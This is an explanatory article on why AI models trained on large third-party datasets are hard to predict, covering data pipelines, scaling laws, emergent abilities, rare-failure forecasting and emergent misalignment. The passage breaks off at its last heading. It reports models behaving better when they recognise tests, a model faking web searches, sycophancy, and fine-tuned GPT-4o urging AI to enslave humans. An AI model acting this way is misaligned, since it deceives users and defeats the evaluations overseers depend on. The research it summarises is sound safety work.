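# Why AI models trained on large third-party datasets are hard to predict, and what that does to accountability

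## What are these models trained on, and who knows what is in it?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The organisation that trains it, called the developer, gathers an enormous body of text, the training corpus. The developer then runs an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's predictions fit that text well. The developer does not write rules for what the model should say. Image generators are trained in much the same way. Most of a training corpus is third-party data, meaning material that other people created and the developer scraped from the web, licensed, downloaded as a ready-made dataset or bought from a vendor.

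No developer has read more than a small fraction of the data these models are trained on, so when a model gives dangerous advice or slanders someone, it is hard to say who should have foreseen it and who should be held responsible.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates it with the line "to be or not to …". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gives "the" a high probability here, the training procedure computes a large error (the loss) and adjusts the weights to make "the" less likely and "be" more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any text. The model will also comply with a request for hate speech, because it has not yet been trained to refuse.

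The developer does that steering in post-training, by training the model further on examples of good answers and then on rewards. People rate the model's answers, and the procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics and code.

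Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The developer can do it, but so can anyone else with a copy of the weights, such as a hospital that wants a model to write in the style of its discharge letters.

### One web page, from author to user

Suppose a retired mechanic publishes a web page on how to bleed the brakes of an old van. The mechanic decides what the page says and can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, to stay out. Nobody records whether the advice is correct.

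Whoever runs the crawler decides which pages to fetch. The main public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts at over 300 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that Common Crawl's crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in one fortnight. The mechanic's page may still be missing, because crawlers find pages through links, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) points out that a blog with few links to it is less likely to be found. Common Crawl documents this step well. It keeps the raw page and the extracted text, and *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes an index with one row per page, giving its host, its language, whether the fetch succeeded and where the content is stored. The large developers also run their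 own crawlers, which outsiders know much less about. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) says that nobody outside Anthropic, Google or OpenAI knows how their crawlers choose pages.

Next, somebody turns the raw crawl into a dataset that others can train on, and one crawl can feed many such datasets. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) traces Common Crawl to Google's T5 through a dataset called C4, to OpenAI's GPT-3 through a filtered copy, and to the BLOOM and Falcon models through two further datasets. The mechanic's page could therefore reach developers who have never dealt with one another. Dataset makers decide what to keep, and their records are patchy. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a widely used text collection, stated that no dataset for training massive language models had been "seriously documented by its creators".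 *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) counted 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and found documentation for 30.9% of them. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, so the most used datasets are more often documented, although the paper counted any documentation page that was not blank.

Filtering removes most of what the crawler collected. Outsiders can examine this process in unusual detail for Olmo 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and code along with the model. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases.

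| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl captures | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on spam, adult sites, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Documents in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

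About one capture in eighty survived, though a distinct page had better odds because many of the discarded captures were copies. Researchers set the rules, but a small program called the quality classifier scored each page, and no person judged the mechanic's page. Ettinger and colleagues trained the classifier to favour text resembling four existing collections of explanations and chatbot conversations, so "quality" here means something like "reads like a helpful answer". A clear, confident page with the wrong brake procedure could score well.

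The developer then decides how much of each kind of text to use. For Olmo 3, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula to their test scores and picked the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture had a larger share of science and software text than the web does. The team also repeated high-scoring pages. In one example from their paper, they drop the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and use the top 5% seven times. Few developers publish comparable detail. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), they usually share the date when data collection stopped, the number of tokens and the main sources. A company that lets anyone download a model's weights does not necessarily release its training data.

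Whoever fine-tunes the model inherits that gap. A fine-tuner chooses the new, smaller dataset and can document it, but generally has no way to inspect the data the original model was trained on. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model into a product, may be a further step away. For example, a chain of garages that offers customers a chatbot decides what the chatbot is for and writes the standing instructions that precede every conversation. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide that the US standards agency is now revising, warns that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks different from those the developer had in mind. The garage chain might not realise that a model that is harmless for drafting emails could be harmful when customers ask about their brakes.

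The user decides only what to ask. The customer reading the brake advice cannot see the mechanic's page it may have come from. At most, a log of the conversation remains, and it may become training data, since OpenAI lists user data among its training sources.

### Kinds of training data

OpenAI lists the kinds of data it trains on in a disclosure that California law now requires. According to Orr's summary, they are publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, machine-generated ("synthetic") data, and human-labelled and user data. These differ in who made them and in how much the developer can find out about them.

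Scraped and licensed text are both clearly third-party. With licensed text, the developer has a contract and a supplier to ask about the data. With scraped text, it has only a web address, which may no longer work. User-generated data includes forum posts, which the developer scrapes or licenses, and conversations with the developer's own product. The users' side of those conversations is also third-party because users wrote it, even though the developer controls the collection. For vendor-labelled data, a contractor's workers write example answers or rate the model's attempts. This data is third-party because the developer sets the instructions but buys the result from the contractor; the same work by the developer's own staff would not be.

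Machine-generated data is harder to classify. If the developer's own model wrote it, the developer created it, at least formally, but often another organisation's model wrote it. More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens came from synthetic datasets, including CraneMath. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use an existing set of rewritten mathematical web pages, but it carried licence restrictions because its makers had generated it with Meta's Llama models. They created CraneMath instead by having Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite the underlying pages. Alibaba has not disclosed what it trained Qwen3 on, so even Olmo 3's exceptionally open corpus contains billions of tokens shaped by data that its makers cannot inspect. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, describe this general problem as a second layer of unknown sources, and they warn that biases and proprietary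 material can pass from one model to the next.

### How much text there is, and documentation debt

Training corpora have grown quickly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists about 1.8 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 (2024). Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 used roughly six times as many.

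A thousand people reading full time would need about 120 years to read Olmo 3's training mix. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, reports word and token counts for its parts, and two of its large collections have about 0.62 words per token. At that ratio, Olmo 3's mix holds about 3.7 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, gets through 30 million words a year. Skipping repeated pages might halve the time. Llama 3's training data would take the same thousand people more than three centuries.

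Bender, Gebru and colleagues say a project falls into documentation debt when its datasets are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". They adapted the term from software, where "technical debt" is the burden a team takes on by putting speed ahead of quality, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains. Smaller datasets can still be documented later. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) fully described BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, years after other researchers had begun training on it, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* did the same more briefly for over 200 datasets. Nobody can do this by hand for trillions of tokens, and the problem grows as more people build on data they misunderstand.

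Bender, Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover. Some small projects work roughly this way. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on 33.7 million documents from three openly licensed sources, with the source, language and quality score stored alongside the text. The trade-off is a smaller corpus. It has about 20 billion tokens, a three-hundredth of Olmo 3's, though a thousand readers would still need five months to read it.

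Olmo 3 complicates the argument because its makers did document a corpus of trillions of tokens. They recorded each processing step and used classifiers to label every web page by topic and quality. These records describe how the corpus was made, but they don't establish whether its pages are true, libellous or dangerous. The corpus could still contain something like the links to child abuse material that auditors found in the image dataset LAION-5B. The account of the process is also incomplete. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 corpus, reports that repeated passages in the web portion are marked for removal, with no instructions for applying the marks. These passages make up 1.63% of the text but occur in 14.3% of the documents. *SwaFlow* left them in, but another team could remove them and so train on different text from the same published corpus.

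### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call these models unpredictable may mean any of four things, and a remedy for one of them can leave the others untouched.

People who call these models hard to predict may mean that the developer does not know, before training, what the model will be able to do. Ettinger and colleagues ran into this problem while planning Olmo 3. They wanted to choose their data by testing small models, but on certain tasks small models score no better than chance, so their scores don't show whether a larger model will manage the task. They had to devise finer measures to get any signal from the small models.

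A developer may also know roughly what a model can do without knowing how it will fail once it is on the market. NIST lists a "higher degree of difficulty in predicting failure modes" among the risks that are new or greater than in ordinary software. The difficulty concerns the emergent properties of large pretrained models, meaning traits that nobody built in deliberately. In April 2025, for instance, changes in post-training made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and CSET recounts that OpenAI had to withdraw the update.

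Variation from one run to the next is easier to explain. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one of the more likely tokens at random, partly because always picking the most likely one makes long answers repetitive. Two customers who type the same question about brakes can therefore get different advice. The deployer can reduce this variation by changing a setting, and can measure it by asking the same question a thousand times. The variation has little to do with third-party data, since it would remain even if someone had read and approved the whole corpus.

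The last meaning is that nobody may be able to establish why a model gave a harmful answer. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that training leaves no link from the weights back to the documents. The documents are also only one possible cause, because the training goal, the surrounding software and the earlier conversation affect an answer too. Sometimes the source can be found. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025) describes a case from May 2024 in which Google's AI search produced advice to put glue in pizza, and a journalist traced the idea to a single Reddit post more than ten years old. But the advice was bizarre enough to search for, and Google's product looks up web pages when a user asks a question, so the post may have reached the answer without passing through the weights. Ordinary bad advice about brakes, blended in training from thousands of repair pages, would be much harder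 to trace.

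## What can be predicted about a model before it is released?

A developer can forecast a large model's average error quite closely before training it. Forecasts of particular abilities are much less reliable, and nobody can list beforehand everything a model will do once millions of people use it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic argued that average error falls smoothly as a developer puts more resources into training, while the specific abilities, the questions users bring and the answers they get remain hard to foresee. They also expected companies to invest in larger models because the average gain is predictable, and then to release products whose effects they can't anticipate.

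Researchers have since learned to forecast some abilities and some failures, but the contrast still holds.

### Average error

A developer forecasts average error with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of smaller training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power spent on training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the version that researchers use most. In more familiar letters it is:

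L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the corpus became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The researchers fit the other constants to their small runs. The two fractions shrink slowly as N and D grow. If α were 0.05, doubling N would shrink the first fraction by about 3%.

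OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power, using a simpler formula in which loss depends only on computing power. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, and the final loss matched it closely. Getting a good fit takes care, however. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could see no scaling law in their small models when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

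However, loss measures only how much probability the model gave, on average, to the token that actually came next. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 means that this probability typically rises from about 13.5% to 15%. The developer can't tell from that whether the model can explain how to bleed the brakes of an old van. The formula also reflects almost nothing about the content of third-party data. D counts tokens, and the fitted constants depend on the general kind of text. A few hundred pages with the wrong brake procedure would hardly change those constants, but they could still teach the model something nobody intended.

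### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Ganguli and colleagues illustrated the problem with three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone extrapolating from the small models' results would have expected the largest one to fail.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one case, models were tested on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame.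 Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same broad design but more weights (540 billion), so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged the cause, which was the model's size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

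| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model improves gradually, but its scores rise sharply near the end. A small test exaggerates this effect because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering a question fully correctly will probably score zero on a hundred questions and look completely incapable.

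Schaeffer and colleagues had good evidence for this. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the same answers showed steady improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

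Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved while scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement couldn't be used to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

That objection matters for deciding whether to release a model. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened the idea that something abrupt must happen inside the model, but a customer with a van on a ramp needs every step of the brake procedure to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. A developer could forecast that score from the success rate on single steps, but only after thinking of the task and measuring the steps in smaller models. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability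 that models place on the wrong options. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right option a higher probability than each of the others, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) takes a third position, that luck plays a large part in whether a model gains an ability. The team trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed at each size. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers than those in training and one that had not. As model size increased, ability rose smoothly with some seeds and jumped with others. The two groups remained when the team switched to a continuous score, so strict scoring could not explain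 them. The likelihood of learning the skill mostly rose gradually with model size, but any one model had either learned it or failed to.

The share of exam questions in the training data affected how likely a model was to score near zero on the exam. Zhao and colleagues took a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its last layers in 80 different random ways and trained each copy on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions in the mix, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around the level of guessing or better. These experiments used small or partly reset models because nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes experiments in which most seeds led to similar abilities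 at similar stages, but a few runs differed substantially. A developer who trains one very large model can't tell beforehand whether it will be one of those few.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others. Researchers have found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in the internal workings of models. The survey also describes how these jumps could coexist with a smooth scaling law. A model may learn thousands of small skills, each quite abruptly, at times that depend on how often each skill is useful in the training data, and together these jumps look like a smooth curve.

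### How well can developers forecast abilities now?

How well a model's performance can be predicted depends heavily on how far the forecaster extrapolates and how much else stays the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in method could change the trend. On one test of common sense, one research group found a clean trend and another found an erratic one, although both had trained models on the same public corpus. Their methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

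Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a power law directly to test accuracy and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. The average error across twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

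These findings do not really conflict, given what the Apple team held constant.

 

The team kept the mix of training data and the ratio of tokens to weights fixed and extrapolated by less than a factor of seven. It also left out of the fit any run that scored within five points of guessing, where a sudden rise would begin. Within those limits, forecasts keep improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on other models' published training histories to predict how test scores develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard fitted curve. It predicts from the scores a model has already reached, so it helps most once training is under way.

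Outside those limits, forecasters have less evidence to work with. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Post-training also makes forecasting harder. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), it can substantially change a model's performance without changing the computing power used for pretraining, the quantity many forecasts start from.

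Changes in the data may matter most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that two models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, but only if the pretraining data is the same. A developer who introduces a new crawl, filter or licensed collection can no longer assume this. Third-party data therefore limits how well a developer can forecast abilities, even after measuring everything else well.

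Methods for predicting dangerous abilities are at an early stage. Barez and colleagues describe one in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. Researchers could use the pattern to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more computing power. Other researchers look for warning signs inside a model before its behaviour changes. Nearly all of the evidence for these signs comes from going back over saved copies of a model after researchers knew what it had learned.

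### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

All these forecasts depend on tests that somebody has written. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until a user happens to ask for it. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players discovered that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, so the makers had in effect given the public access to all of GPT-3 without meaning to.

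Another weakness of hand-written tests is that models can often recognise them, and may then behave better than they will in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

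Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations instead, so they didn't have to invent test questions. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, but excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

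When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content. In those categories it was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replays. The rates predicted by the replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. That assumption gave a larger error than the replays in 11 of the 20 categories and a smaller one in the other nine. The replays are most useful when behaviour changes a lot, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

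The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they may be able to fix. They also found that replays would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This finding is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they checked for it after the fact.

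Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. The team used a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations and correctly predicted, in 63.9% of comparisons, which of two models would misbehave more.

Even with OpenAI's own data, replays can reveal only what occurs in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays.

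### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations about car repair and finds no dangerous brake advice. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. For a rate of 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, but not lower ones.

A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number could also be zero, and the test results are consistent with both. The developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure to lower the upper limit to one failure in 100 million uses. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which hand-written tests are not. The developer therefore knows that thousands of failures are possible without knowing of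 any specific failure, and courts may have to decide whether that makes the harm foreseeable.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of clean tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply on the thousandth attempt, because the software picks each token partly at random. The method measures that small chance for each query and works out how large it is likely to become among many more queries. It has five steps:

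1. The developer chooses a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and collects perhaps 1,000 queries that might produce it.
2. For each query, the developer estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply will show the behaviour. One way is to generate many replies and count. A cheaper way is to pick one harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model gives to exactly those words.
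3. The developer keeps the ten queries with the highest probabilities, since most of the risk comes from queries like these.
4. The developer converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line here, and the developer fits one.
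5. The developer extends the line to the scale of deployment and converts the score back into a probability. For 100,000 queries, the relevant point is the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach.

A simplified example with two points shows how the risk grows. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). Moving to queries that are ten times rarer shrinks the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of what it was. On a straight line that ratio repeats, so the size falls to 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 50. The developer may have seen no failures in testing, yet should expect some user to find a query that produces one about once in fifty tries.

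A behaviour that is very unlikely on any single query can also become likely over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, that rose to 86%. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a product look safer than it is.

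Even a forecast that is right to within a factor of ten could give a rate of 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100, and more than a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than that. Most of the experiments also tracked one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with freely generated replies, the team correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day.

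Several teams have since worked on measuring the small probabilities more precisely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of a single rare event and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour for developers to study. None of the earlier training methods it compares did better than the simple baseline of fine-tuning the model on genuine examples collected by brute-force sampling. That baseline gets harder to use as the behaviour gets rarer, because finding the first examples takes more sampling.

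More precise measurement won't help if the queries change. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as queries in the test, and they didn't study what happens when this is false. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking and that users find new uses for new models. Queries can also change without an attacker, for example if a garage chain starts servicing electric vans a month after launching its chatbot. Customers would then ask about brakes that also recharge the battery, and a forecast fitted to questions about older vans would give no upper limit on how often the chatbot's answers were dangerous.

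## How does training data produce behaviour that nobody intended?

Researchers have found three main ways that training data produces unintended behaviour. A model can pick up a behaviour from the text in its pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning on a small dataset about one subject can change how the model behaves on quite different subjects. A model can also learn to link a behaviour with an accidental feature of its training examples, such as formal wording.

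### What the corpus says about AI

Web text contains a great deal about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how models might deceive their makers. A chatbot writes in the role of an AI assistant, so this material might affect how it acts in that role. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training four models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

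The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, it used lists of terms to remove documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. It trained the other two on ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

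The team then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developer or user wants. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developer's goals or secretly give it the model's own. Some questions were drawn from articles, and the machine-written documents covered situations like these. The rest were drawn from textbooks. The team produced no documents for them, so the answers to these show whether the effect spreads to new situations.

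| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models prone to misbehave. The extra bad examples also made little difference, and none on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect. Simple memorisation can't explain this effect, which was just as clear on questions without matching documents.

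Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When the test included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples still made fewer misaligned choices on the article questions than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The model with bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The team suggests that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to steer away from it. However, some of the harm did last when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining. Counting the stories about evil AI in a corpus would therefore have been a poor way for a developer to predict how the finished model would behave.

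The experiment was limited to one training run for each mixture, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences. The models were far less capable than frontier models, and choosing between two described actions is much simpler than working as an agent. The good examples also did not protect the models against the effect of narrow fine-tuning described next.

### Narrow data, broad change

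In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the team calls emergent misalignment. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended illegal acts. On eight test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

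The control experiments help to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't show it either. The effect was also absent when models were fine-tuned on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

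The 20% figure probably overstates how often the model misbehaves. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still a large change to result from a dataset that contains no opinions.

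Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a representation of a malicious character that the model already has, the model responds to the intent or context that the data implies, or the behaviour comes from properties of the training process. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue against the first. They found that the harm was concentrated on prompts resembling the training data, whereas a model that had simply switched to a malicious character should give bad answers everywhere.

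Li and colleagues measured how closely each test prompt resembled the training prompts by comparing the original model's internal activity on that prompt, before fine-tuning, with its average activity on the training prompts. The further apart the two were, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

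### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The form of the training data strongly affects how much misalignment it produces. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content either as advice or as computer code, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers in medicine, finance or sport, each in the form of advice, tutoring, critique or summaries. The harm spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. A garage chain that fine-tuned its chatbot on bad repair advice would therefore have more reason to worry about the chatbot's financial advice than about its summaries of repair manuals. Tests that only asked about cars would miss any harmful financial advice.

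Large models seem more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 openly available models, training each one twice. Only two showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it once.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the coding skill. They conclude that broad misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Betley and colleagues, however, tracked a smaller model during training and doubted that early stopping would work. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on risky financial advice and found that misalignment generally grew as the models fitted the data more closely. They tried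 several training schedules, but none greatly reduced misalignment without fitting the data less closely. Stopping early may work for some models and datasets, but developers would have to test for broad misalignment during training to know when to stop.

The choice of examples also matters, in ways that are hard to see by reading them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed and retrained the model without some of them. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the data,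 about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as training on the whole set.

Paulo and colleagues used a program to rate how harmful each text was, but removing the fifth it rated most harmful barely changed the misalignment rate. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a dataset that one developer has cleaned successfully may still misalign another developer's model.

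In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge caution about the whole literature. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial traits of the dataset. Earlier researchers had reported that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the damage, but that rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

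### Could someone foresee this by reading the data?

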